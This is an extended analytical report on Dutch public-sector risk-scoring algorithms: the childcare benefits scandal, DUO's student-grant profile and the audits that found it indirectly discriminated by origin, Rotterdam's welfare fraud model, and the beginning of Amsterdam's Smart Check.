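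Another rule depended on the size of the debt. People who could not afford to repay within the standard 24 months could ask for a personal plan based on their means, under which the office would write off part of the debt. The office refused these plans to anyone it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. The law required it to prove this, but from at least 2012 to 2019 it automatically labelled people whose debts exceeded certain thresholds, one of which was €3,000. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label. A later sample suggested that about 94 per cent of the labels were wrong, according to figures collected by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

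In a hypothetical case, a family's childcare costs €1,000 a month, and the benefit covers 80 per cent. Over the year they receive €9,600 and should pay €2,400 themselves, but they pay €2,000, which is €400 too little.

Under a proportional rule, the office would recognise €11,600 of costs. The family would be entitled to 80 per cent of that, or €9,280, and would owe €320. Under the strict rule, they are entitled to nothing and owe the full €9,600, thirty times as much. Because the debt is above €3,000, the office presumes intent or gross negligence and refuses a personal plan. They must repay €400 a month for two years. If the office also stops the current benefit and the child stays in care, they pay €1,400 a month instead of €200. A personal plan at, say, €100 a month would have cost them €2,400 over the same two years.

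The family's conduct is the same in the €320 and €9,600 versions. The all-or-nothing rule created the large debt, and the office then treated the size of the debt as evidence of bad faith.

The label was also more common among recipients of foreign descent. The Institute found it in the files of 3.25 per cent of them in 2014, compared with 0.48 per cent of recipients of Dutch descent. These figures are less reliable than the selection rates because they come from a search of free-text notes, which could miss some cases and wrongly include others. More frequent checks would lead to more labels, as would larger benefits, because a household that had received more could more easily pass the threshold. A rule based only on an amount of money could therefore perpetuate an earlier inequality, and perhaps increase it.

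### The dispute over causes

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) argues that the model was discriminatory by design. Amnesty says that choosing nationality as a risk factor reveals an assumption that people of some nationalities are more likely to commit fraud, and that using it amounted to racial profiling. It also says the tax authority had an incentive to recover as much money as possible, because it had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination.

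Others place the main cause in the law, the courts that upheld it and the group investigations. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry emphasised how harshly the office applied the rules, but did not settle whether this had affected everyone equally. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens report, an advisory committee had earlier concluded that the office deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them. On this view, many native Dutch families suffered from the same rules, and a focus on algorithms puts too little blame on parliament and the judges. Statistics Netherlands found that nearly half of the recognised victims were born abroad, which is a striking share, but more than half were born in the Netherlands.

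Much of this disagreement comes from treating who was harmed and why the harm was so great as one question. Biased selection helps explain the first, and the recovery rules explain the second. If the office had picked files at random but kept its recovery rules, fewer parents of foreign descent and more other parents would have been ruined. If it had kept the biased selection but used a proportional recovery rule, the family in the example would still have faced an unfair check, but would have owed €320. The recovery rules therefore contributed more than the model to the total financial harm. The unequal distribution of that harm is a separate wrong, which gentler rules would have reduced but not removed.

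The argument about racism does not depend on the model either. The nationality searches are stronger evidence that the tax authority used origin directly than a scorecard with dozens of indicators is. In 2022 the state secretary acknowledged that the authority's conduct around the fraud register included forms of institutional racism. A letter published by the Tweede Kamer that year accepted that government procedures can disadvantage people by ethnic origin even when nobody intends it.

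Sandra Palmen's internal memo of March 2017 supports focusing on how the office handled cases. Palmen called its conduct towards parents wrongly accused of fraud reprehensible and recommended compensating them. The model had been running for almost four years when she wrote the memo, but she did not need to know how it worked to see the problem. The memo became public only in October 2020, shortly before the parliamentary hearings.

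The number of victims is also in dispute. According to NL Times, the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 compensated parents were not victims, based on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. The dispute is about "stop letters", which warned parents that the office was about to end their benefit and gave them a chance to respond. The government treated a missing letter as a sign of bias and compensated those parents. NRC's sources say that many of the compensated parents had in fact received a letter, that officials warned of this from the start, and that successive state secretaries blocked the use of the mailing records. The government's audit service had confirmed earlier in 2026 that the records existed and were accurate.

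The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings when NRC asked, though it later rejected the figure. It said that nobody could reach a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents because the records were widely assumed to be incomplete. Both positions have some merit. Accurate records can show that the office sent a warning, but a parent who received it may still have lost a year's benefit because of €400.

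The exact number of victims matters less for judging the model than it seems. Compensation under the redress scheme depends on how the office treated a parent, not on why an official reviewed her file. If NRC is right, perhaps 24,000 victims remain, and nobody has established how many of them the model selected. The dispute also does not affect the Institute's selection rates, which cover all recipients, whether or not they later received compensation.

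### What an audit of the model could have prevented

If an independent team had tested the model perfectly in early 2013 and had the power to stop it, the team would have rejected the citizenship indicator and noticed that people with dual nationality scored high even without it. The office would have had to justify the remaining inputs or give up the model. Several thousand people a year might have avoided a high-risk mark, and some of them might have avoided having a payment delayed for months. The CAF would have had no scores to assess its tips with, and the office would have had no model to borrow from for other selection rules.

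The number of ruined families might have fallen much less. The office had a fixed number of reviewers, and without the model they would have reviewed files from some other source. Staff could still have searched for Ghanaian applicants, investigated whole agencies and entered unverified tips in a register. Most important, the family with €400 unpaid would have owed €9,600 however their file had reached a reviewer.

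## The student-grant checks: indirect discrimination without a nationality field

Removing the citizenship indicator would have left much of the childcare model's inequality in place. The Dutch student-grant checks are a clearer case of indirect discrimination, because their risk profile never used nationality or origin.

The education agency DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claimed it by registering at an address where they did not live. From 2012 until June 2023, DUO used a risk profile to choose which students to check. Its three inputs were the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 350,000 students received a score.

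Unlike the childcare model, the profile did not learn from past cases. According to the government's answers in the Tweede Kamer, DUO developed it during a pilot with municipalities and social investigators, before the law behind the checks took effect in 2012. The data protection regulator's predecessor had advised on the bill, which discussed the selection model.

### How three facts became a score

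The profile used one formula for everyone:

risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for basic vocational courses (MBO levels 1 and 2), 1.1 for advanced vocational courses (MBO levels 3 and 4), 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some students over 20. It depended on how long they had lived away from home and on mismatches between the ages in DUO's records and those in the municipal register.

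Distance and age contributed most of the points. The table gives the scores that Holstege and colleagues published for students aged 19 or 20 with no adjustment.

| Distance to parents | Basic vocational | Advanced vocational | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 132 | 121 | 110 | 88 |
| Up to 1 km | 114 | 105 | 95 | 76 |
| 2–5 km | 90 | 83 | 75 | 60 |
| 5–10 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
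| 10–20 km | 48 | 44 | 40 | 32 |
| 20–50 km | 30 | 28 | 25 | 20 |
| 50–500 km | 24 | 22 | 20 | 16 |

A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, and 80 or more as very high. Younger students scored higher. At 5 to 10 kilometres, for example, a student under 19 started with 75 points and one over 24 with 35.

For some students, the type of education alone decided the risk label. A 21-year-old living seven kilometres from her parents started with 55 points. Her score became 66 (high risk) if she took a basic vocational course and 44 (medium risk) if she went to university. If DUO did not know the parents' address, the student scored zero and went into a separate "unknown" category, which staff gave low priority.

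### From a score to a home visit

DUO staff worked through regional lists in order of score and decided whom to check. Their instructions excluded student houses and care institutions. Staff considered the size of the home, the number of residents and whether the student was registered with relatives. They also considered the distance to the parents, which was already part of the score, so it could count against a student twice.

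An outside firm then visited the address or questioned neighbours and sent DUO a report. If DUO concluded that the student did not live there, it reclaimed the extra grant and could add a fine.

In 2014 the profile labelled 42,800 students as high risk, and staff had a lot of discretion in selecting about 2,400 of them for home visits. A test of the score alone would have missed most of the decisions that determined who was visited.

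### Using national statistics to test for origin

In June 2023, several news outlets reported that DUO disproportionately checked students with a migration background. The education minister immediately stopped the selection process, and DUO switched to random checks. The ministry hired PwC to investigate, but the firm had no data on individual students' origin, so it compared neighbourhoods. It found it plausible that DUO had checked applicants in areas with many migrants more often than their risk scores would predict.

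DUO also engaged Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. DUO held no data on students' origin, which privacy law restricts, but the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, had this data. DUO gave the office its records of the checks, and the office returned the number of students by origin in 1,401 groups, such as all students in a given risk category. It rounded the numbers to the nearest ten and withheld results for very small groups. DUO and the auditors never learned the origin of any individual student.

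Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (May 2024) presented the results. The main dataset covered all 248,650 recipients of the grant on 1 February 2014. Students counted as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. If only their grandparents had migrated, they counted as Dutch.

In the central test, students with a non-European background were twice as likely to get a high-risk label as students of Dutch origin. The published shares imply rates of about 28 and 14 per cent. The gap grew when staff chose whom to check. Staff selected more than 3 per cent of students with a non-European background, compared with about half a per cent of those of Dutch origin.

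| Stage in 2014 | Share with a non-European background | Likelihood relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 22.0% | – |
| Labelled high risk | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a check | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visit found no misuse | 45.5% | 3.0 times |
| DUO established misuse | 86.3% | – |

Even among students with a high-risk label, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Some of this gap could still have come from the score, because staff started at the top of the list and the highest category had the largest share of students with a non-European background.

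Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the bias in manual selection arose. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, PwC reported that it was already known in 2010 that staff mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name". DUO did not change the profile in response.

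### What the home visits can and cannot prove

The results of the visits could support a defence of DUO. The published figures imply that DUO recorded misuse in about 60 per cent of visits to students with a non-European background and 17 per cent of visits to everyone else. If the visits were reliable, this would suggest that staff were not sending inspectors to the first group on weaker grounds than to the second.

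Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in this group mostly to excessive checking. Excessive checking explains why there were more findings, but not why a larger share of the visits produced one. The two groups may have differed in actual misuse, staff may have used different grounds to select students from each group, or inspectors may have judged similar evidence differently. According to Erasmus Magazine, PwC reported that DUO itself had noticed "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports.

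Random checks could help separate real misuse from the effects of selection. DUO drew random samples in 2014 and 2017, but they were too small to compare misuse by origin. Whatever the true rates of misuse, students with a non-European background were three times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

### Why the inputs were linked to origin

The national statistics also made it possible to test each input separately. Algorithm Audit found that two of them put students with a non-European background at a disadvantage and the third worked in their favour:

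- **Type of education.** In 2014, 63.3 per cent of students on basic vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13.2 per cent at university. The profile gave vocational students the higher factors.
- **Distance.** More than 40 per cent of students living within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European background. At 50 kilometres or more, the share was 11.1 per cent. The profile gave the most points for short distances.
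- **Age.** Among students aged 25 or over, 43.2 per cent had a non-European background, roughly twice the overall share. The profile gave older students fewer points, which lowered this group's scores but did not cancel out the other two effects.

The audit measured these links but did not look for their social causes. Distance and education may be partly related, since vocational schools are more widely spread across the country than universities and fewer of their students need to move far. On basic vocational courses, the share of students with a non-European background varied little with distance, from 57.5 per cent of those living within a kilometre of their parents to 53.5 per cent of those living furthest away.

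DUO had no nationality field to delete, so to reduce the disparity it would have had to change the inputs it used, or their weights, and then recount who was selected.

### A misleading result in 2019

For 2019, the same test unexpectedly found that students with a non-European background were labelled high-risk at 0.9 times the rate of students of Dutch origin. By then most recipients were vocational students, because the grant had ended for new students in higher education in 2015.

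DUO often had no parental address for refugees and other immigrants, so they fell into an "unknown" category and scored zero. In 2019, about 71 per cent of the students in this category had a non-European background. Counting them as students without a high-risk label made the profile look fair.

Leaving out the students without a score changes the result. Among those who received one, about 48 per cent of students with a non-European background were classed as high risk, compared with 34 per cent of all others. For 2014, the figures were 37 and 16 per cent. In 2019, staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select students with a non-European background, so an auditor who had looked only at the 0.9 figure would have passed a process with a large disparity.

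### Searching for disadvantaged groups without origin data

Some organisations cannot get statistics on origin. For them, Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, refined an unsupervised bias detection method that Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya published in 2021. The method searches for groups that a system treats differently, and users don't have to specify which groups to compare. Holstege's team tried it on DUO's data because they could check the results against the national statistics.

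They used the 214,599 recipients in 2014 who had a known distance, and again defined equal treatment as an equal probability of a high-risk label. The program knew each student's education type, age band, distance band and whether the student was high risk. It then worked as follows:

1. It put all students in one cluster.
2. It chose the cluster in which the high-risk label varied most. A cluster where half the students have the label varies more than one where almost nobody does.
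3. It split that cluster in two. Each half had a typical student, made up of the most common education type, age band and distance band, and the program placed the other students with whichever typical student they matched on more points.
4. It kept the split only if both halves were above a minimum size, then returned to the second step until no more splits were possible.

A search for groups that differ will usually find some, even in random data. The researchers therefore built the clusters from 80 per cent of the students and tested the differences on the remaining 20 per cent. They also applied a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they tested several clusters at once.

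The program found three clusters. The researchers then used the national statistics to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background.

| Main characteristics | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
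| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences persisted among the students set aside for testing. For 2019, with 38,976 students, the program found two clusters. In one, 17 per cent of students were rated high-risk and an estimated 14 per cent had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 46 and 36 per cent.

The method correctly identified the students of concern, but DUO was an easy case because the three facts the program received almost entirely determined the label. Anyone with the formula could have worked out who scored high. The method should be more useful when an auditor cannot see the formula or when it is too complicated to read.

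It also cannot identify what the members of a cluster have in common beyond the data it receives. Without the national statistics, it would have shown only that vocational students living near their parents were often rated high risk. Someone would still have had to suspect a link with origin and investigate it.

The clusters also understate the disparity. The estimates imply that only about a third of the students with a non-European background were in the high-risk cluster, and about half were in the middle one. If every student had faced the average rate of their cluster, 28 per cent of those with a non-European background would have been high risk, compared with 18 per cent of the others. The actual figures were 37 and 16 per cent.

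Clustering can miss a disadvantaged group if the group is small or spread evenly across the clusters. The result also depends on the settings. In an earlier run, described in Algorithm Audit's 2024 addendum, the cluster with the highest risk consisted entirely of students on advanced vocational courses, leaving out basic vocational students, the group with the largest share of non-European backgrounds. Both runs excluded students with an unknown distance. They also examined only the label, so neither could detect the larger disparity in manual selection.

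An agency that can get counts from a statistics office should request them first, then use clustering to look for groups nobody had thought to compare. It can run both tests before the first home visit. In 2012, DUO could have applied its draft profile to existing grant recipients and requested the same table.

### Why the missing evidence mattered in law

To justify the disparity, DUO had to show that the profile served a legitimate aim and was an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Preventing misuse of a grant is a legitimate aim, so DUO's defence depended on whether the profile's three inputs helped to find misuse.

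The random samples from 2014 and 2017 provided some evidence of how well the profile predicted misuse, because DUO had chosen those students without using it. A later analysis found that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough. Distance had some predictive value, but only in certain bands and only for students in higher professional education or university. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, concluded that age and type of education were neither suitable nor necessary for predicting misuse.

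The data protection regulator reached a similar conclusion in a report of 11 November 2024. It found that DUO had based the risk factors on "experience and common sense", according to *Netherlands*, DataGuidance's summary of the report. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. Because the distinctions between students had no objective justification, the regulator found a breach of Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, which requires personal data processing to be lawful, fair and transparent.

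The profile explicitly distinguished students by education, age and distance, which indirectly distinguished them by origin. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reported that the regulator considered this indirect discrimination against students with a migration background. The regulator also criticised DUO for never evaluating how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

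If the samples had shown that vocational students misused the grant much more often, DUO would have had a serious argument. A court would then have had to decide whether the benefit of detecting more misuse outweighed the burden on students with a non-European background, and whether DUO could have found misuse in a less harmful way. The case does not settle how much predictive value would have been enough.

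### The apology and the repayments

The education minister and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, before the national statistics were available. The minister later wrote to about 5,000 students who had been checked. Eighty-three of them met with the ministry and DUO.

On 29 October 2024, the district court of Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because indirect discrimination had affected how students were selected for checks. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled DUO's decision.

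About 80 similar cases were pending. Two weeks after the ruling, the government decided to reverse all fines and repayment demands that had resulted from the profile between 2012 and June 2023, without waiting for students to ask. The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science expected to return just over €47 million to about 10,000 students, or roughly €4,700 each, and to spend another €14 million carrying out the decision. It accepted that students who had deliberately misused the grant would also get their money back.

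DUO began the repayments in September 2025. In April 2026 the government also accepted liability for the damage its decisions had caused (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026). About 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty are to be offered €500. About 10,000 who received a penalty can choose between €2,000 plus interest and an individual assessment of their losses. Up to 4,000 people visited during the pilots of 2009–2012 can submit their own applications.

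The ministry expects this compensation to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. It aims to finish the repayments in 2028 and the last individual assessments in 2030.

The random checks that replaced the profile in 2023 were meant to be temporary. In 2024 the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (OCW) said some form of risk-based checking was necessary. It promised to test whether possible inputs to a new process correlate with migration background and to have independent experts examine the algorithm. In June 2026, a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services, citing DUO as an example. *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (Advalvas, 2026) reports the commission's concern that selecting people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a prohibited distinction.

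## Rotterdam's welfare model: language and other variables linked to origin

Unlike DUO's profile, which had three inputs and a formula anyone could work through by hand, Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 inputs and required a computer to calculate a score. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine to see if they still qualified for their benefit. About 20 inputs concerned language, including how well the person knew Dutch.

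### How the city built the model

The city began the project in August 2016 and hired the consultancy Accenture and the Hogeschool Rotterdam, a university of applied sciences. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team's own account, the aim was to predict when someone was receiving more benefit than they were entitled to. Although the project was called "welfare fraud analytics", the team did not try to predict fraud, because the data often could not show intent. A past case counted as irregular if the investigation had led the city to reclaim money or to end or change the benefit.

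In the data for an early version of the model, people recorded as living outside Rotterdam, such as in Breda or Suriname, very often had irregular benefits. Investigators had probably entered those addresses after discovering where the person really lived, so the model was using the results of the investigations it was supposed to predict. The team then reconstructed what the city had known about each person just before the investigation began. The team also tried a model that used only year of birth, sex and country of birth, which did no better than random selection.

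The city eventually used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts people into groups with a few questions, such as whether someone is under 35 and whether she lives with other adults, and gives each group a value. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The program adds up a person's values from all the trees and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the version used in 2020 and 2021, which had 500 trees with up to nine questions each. It is the technical account of an investigation that the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published in March 2023.

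According to a WIRED article reprinted by PS News (2023), the city trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations. Some began with a random sample, but others came from anonymous tips or themed checks, such as a check on all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the training cases were irregular, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. As with the childcare model, the training data partly reflected whom officials had chosen to check. The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of that size would have included about 880. Age was by far the most influential input, and younger people received higher risk scores.

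Rotterdam ranked roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores, though it might skip people it had investigated the year before. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) says the city used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, but that figure is closer to the number of people scored.

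Some of the people selected only had to hand in bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. In answers to the city council, Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) said a re-examination was a periodic interview and not a fraud investigation, but Braun and colleagues report that small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes loss of the benefit.

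### The pilot of 2017

Rotterdam tested the model before adopting it. Between March and June 2017, investigators re-examined 151 people picked at random from the 1,000 with the highest scores and 101 from all recipients, without knowing which group each person belonged to. The project team had asked for at least 300 investigations, but the steering group limited the pilot to about 250.

| Outcome | High scores | Random group |
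|---|---|---|
| Benefit ended or money reclaimed | 40.4% | 30.7% |
| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Money reclaimed | 23.8% | 24.8% |

Gemeente Rotterdam concluded that the model worked. The gap in the first row could easily be due to chance, since a useless model would produce one at least that large about 13 per cent of the time. The gap in terminations is much harder to explain by chance. But the team also noticed that high scorers were more likely to have left welfare for work or study before anyone could investigate them (8 per cent, compared with 3 per cent of the random group), and suspected that the model was unintentionally predicting who would soon find a job.

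The high scorers were 35 years old on average, 13 years younger than the random group. Among the high scorers, 56 per cent shared a home with other adults in a way that affected their benefit, compared with 16 per cent of the random group. The city had previously investigated all the high scorers, but only 31 per cent of the random group. For 88 per cent of the high scorers, an earlier investigation had found nothing irregular.

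This comparison did not cover origin or language. The pilot had a control group and investigators whom the score could not influence, safeguards that many agencies lack. But its only criterion for success was whether the model found more irregularities than random selection.

### Language and caseworkers' notes

Welfare recipients in the Netherlands must reach a certain level of Dutch or risk a benefit cut. Anyone with eight years of Dutch-language education automatically meets this requirement. An input recording whether someone has met it therefore largely separates people who went to school in the Netherlands from those who did not.

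Language is still an imperfect proxy for origin. Turkish speakers, for example, were underrepresented among people with high scores. Some Dutch-born residents struggle with reading and writing, and some migrants who speak no Dutch come from rich countries, though few of those migrants receive welfare. Nationally, 51 per cent of people on municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background and 9 per cent have a Western one. Rotterdam refused to give the journalists its own figures.

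One input recorded the language a person spoke, with codes for 265 languages. Many recipients had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. People with this code were overrepresented among those with high scores.

Caseworkers also wrote comments about recipients, including their attitude and physical appearance. During development, the team counted how often about 1,400 common words appeared in the interview notes, but this added little to the predictions. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) explains that the deployed model registered only whether a comment was present, so it would treat a compliment and a complaint in the same field identically. Caseworkers were less likely to write comments on attitude for people with poor Dutch, and in one of the journalists' tests the missing comments slightly raised the score.

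### The audit office's review

The Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's independent audit office, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in April 2021. The report examined how the city as a whole managed its algorithms and used the welfare model as an example.

The audit office found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms, nobody with overall responsibility for them, and no guidelines for evaluating them. The city also did not check whether an algorithm performed better than older methods. The 2017 pilot had included such a comparison for the welfare model, but the city retrained the model every year.

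The audit office could not trace how the city had made its ethical choices about the welfare model. Residents had no good way to find out what part the algorithm had played in their invitation to a re-examination. The office also warned that inputs such as low literacy could act as proxies and lead to biased outcomes, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. It did not quantify the risk.

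The city executive accepted all six of the office's recommendations. The trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten went further, calling in a letter to the council for an end to algorithmic profiling of residents until it was clear whether and how it could be lawful (FNV en Platform Burgerrechten, 2021).

Accounts of when and why the city stopped using the model differ slightly. Braun and colleagues write that the city put it on hold in mid-2021, whereas the national Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* states that it was no longer used from the beginning of 2022. WIRED linked the pause to the auditors' findings, while the city told the journalists that its own assessments had uncovered bias it could not remove.

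### Changing one trait at a time

Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries for material on systems like this one. Only Rotterdam provided a trained model that the journalists could run. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and instead sent charts showing the distribution of each input. The charts' source code contained the real data, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed the mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data, but they kept it until publication.

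They used it for two kinds of comparison. The simpler one compared real groups in the training data, such as parents and people without children, by the share whose scores were in the top 10 per cent. The other isolated the effect of a single trait:

1. Take everyone in the training data and make two copies.
2. Set the trait to one value for everyone in the first copy and to another value for everyone in the second, leaving the rest of their data unchanged.
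3. Run both copies through the model.
4. Compare the shares above the high-risk threshold.

Some inputs had to change together because, for example, a person cannot be a parent and have no children. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies and wrote them into their tests. They also ran the tests on artificial data resembling the training set and got mostly similar results.

The results for parenthood show why both comparisons are needed. Parents were overrepresented among the high scores by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the parents' disadvantage came through other inputs, such as relationship history. An auditor who relied on that test alone could have concluded that parenthood hardly mattered, while the city continued to select parents far more often.

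Language had large effects on its own. The journalists also built profiles that changed several traits at once, based partly on interviews with people the city had investigated.

| Change made to everyone in the data | Chance of a high-risk score |
|---|---|
| Poor instead of good Dutch, across all the proficiency inputs | 2.22 times as high |
| Language requirement not met, instead of met 720 days earlier | More than 1.5 times |
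| Mother with money problems, instead of a man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother, instead of a single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

People who were struggling financially were more than twice as likely to get a high-risk score as those who were not. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get one, but in the 2017 pilot they had been underrepresented among the high scorers. The groups are not strictly comparable, but the city had also retrained the model since the pilot, and about 30 per cent of the variables had changed between the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions. A clean result for one year's model would therefore not have guaranteed a clean result for the next.

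Braun and colleagues describe several limits to these tests. Changing one trait can produce unlikely profiles, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The training data also differed from the welfare population, so the exact ratios may not apply to all recipients. The journalists did not have the outcome of each investigation, so they could not tell whether people with poor Dutch had more irregularities or whether the model was more often wrong about them.

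### How well it found irregularities

According to internal documents, the model was 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If random selection finds an irregularity in 21 of every 100 people, selection by the model would find one in 31 or 32, and more than two-thirds of those selected would have no irregularity. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the model's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the city's 50 per cent figure is right, but such a modest improvement is a weak justification for more than doubling the chance of a high-risk score for people with poor Dutch.

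### What the model file added

The audit office and the journalists both identified language as a likely source of discrimination. The audit office inferred the risk from the choice of inputs and the lack of safeguards, while the journalists measured the effect.

The journalists needed the model file to measure the effect of language, because it let them change all the proficiency inputs together and see what happened to the scores. The city had also released a list of variables ranked by their importance to the model, but such a ranking does not show whether an input raises or lowers a score. It can also understate the importance of language, because the effect was spread over many inputs that were ranked separately.

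But the model file could not have shown who was responsible for the model or whether anyone had documented the choices behind it, both of which the audit office had examined. The file also does not define what the model was predicting. Braun and colleagues describe the training cases as labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", but the 2018 project report shows that, at least in the early versions, the label covered any benefit that the city had ended, changed or partly reclaimed. A recipient who had forgotten to report a new housemate could therefore get the same label as one who had lied.

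The WIRED article concluded that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The evidence on ethnicity is indirect, because the data did not record ethnicity and the tests measured language instead. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin, which supports the conclusion. But the investigation could not count how many people of each background the city had selected, a count that Statistics Netherlands later made for DUO.

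Rotterdam was better placed than either reviewer to test for bias, because it had the investigation outcomes, including those from random samples, and could have compared error rates between groups. Its code contained a script to test whether people of a given sex, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented in the top 10 per cent, but the script did not test for language. The city confirmed that it had not used the script, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that internal assessments had revealed bias, unless staff used another test. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* repeats the admission in an account of Amsterdam's later attempt, which did involve tests for bias.

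### The city's reply and later changes

Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings and said its own testing had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before withdrawing the model, and it acknowledged that such a model could never be completely free of bias. It also agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some Dutch-born residents have low literacy too. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said the city had given the journalists access partly to learn from others. The city was working on a new model but would not share the details.

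In November 2023, El Aazani and colleagues published advice on which inputs a city could responsibly use in a welfare risk model. Algorithm Audit had convened them as a commission independent of Rotterdam, made up of two ombudsman's office representatives, two academics and an alderman from Tilburg. They rejected low literacy, postcode, sex, number of children, visits to a psychologist, and caseworkers' judgments of assertiveness and professional appearance. They also considered gradient boosting too complex to explain to a resident who wanted to challenge being selected.

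Their view on low literacy depended on the purpose of the check. A city could have good reason to look for people who struggle with forms if it wanted to help them, but not if selection meant a stressful investigation. They accepted age as an input, along with missed appointments and living arrangements. However, age was also the input with the most serious gap in the training data for Rotterdam's model. A list of permitted inputs would not have revealed that gap, and the commission deliberately left data quality to existing guidelines.

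The city's reforms have concentrated on oversight. A July 2021 plan provided for an algorithm expert and an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). In 2024 the audit office published a milder report on the subject, *Kleur bekennen* ("Showing your colours"). According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, the office identified more than 60 potentially risky algorithms, while the city's register listed only 20 algorithms in total. The audit office called internal supervision weak and argued that elected politicians, not officials, should decide which ethical risks were acceptable. Gemeente Rotterdam later asked the council to adopt a revised framework, citing the audit office's advice and the EU's AI Act as reasons for the revision.

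The national register now lists the old welfare model as a high-risk system that is out of use. The entry's impact assessment field is blank, although the project team had written privacy impact assessments for the development phase and the pilot.

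## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a model tested before use and then dropped

Rotterdam had a script for testing its welfare model for bias but never ran it. Amsterdam began designing a similar model, called Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), in 2019. The city tested the model repeatedly and was prepared to cancel the project if it could not correct the bias. Smart Check never got past a pilot. Of the Dutch cases, it comes closest to a real trial of the remedy that the childcare scandal suggests, which is to audit models before they are used.

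The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the text of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, but data protection law barred it from sharing individual applicants' records. So the journalists wrote their own tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this arrangement the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. But the journalists had to trust the city's totals, and officials could not fully reproduce their own results when they re-ran parts of the earlier analysis.

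### What the city set out to build

Unlike Rotterdam's model, Smart Check assessed new applications. In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payment may be delayed during the investigation. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, told the journalists that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial selection of applications to investigate.

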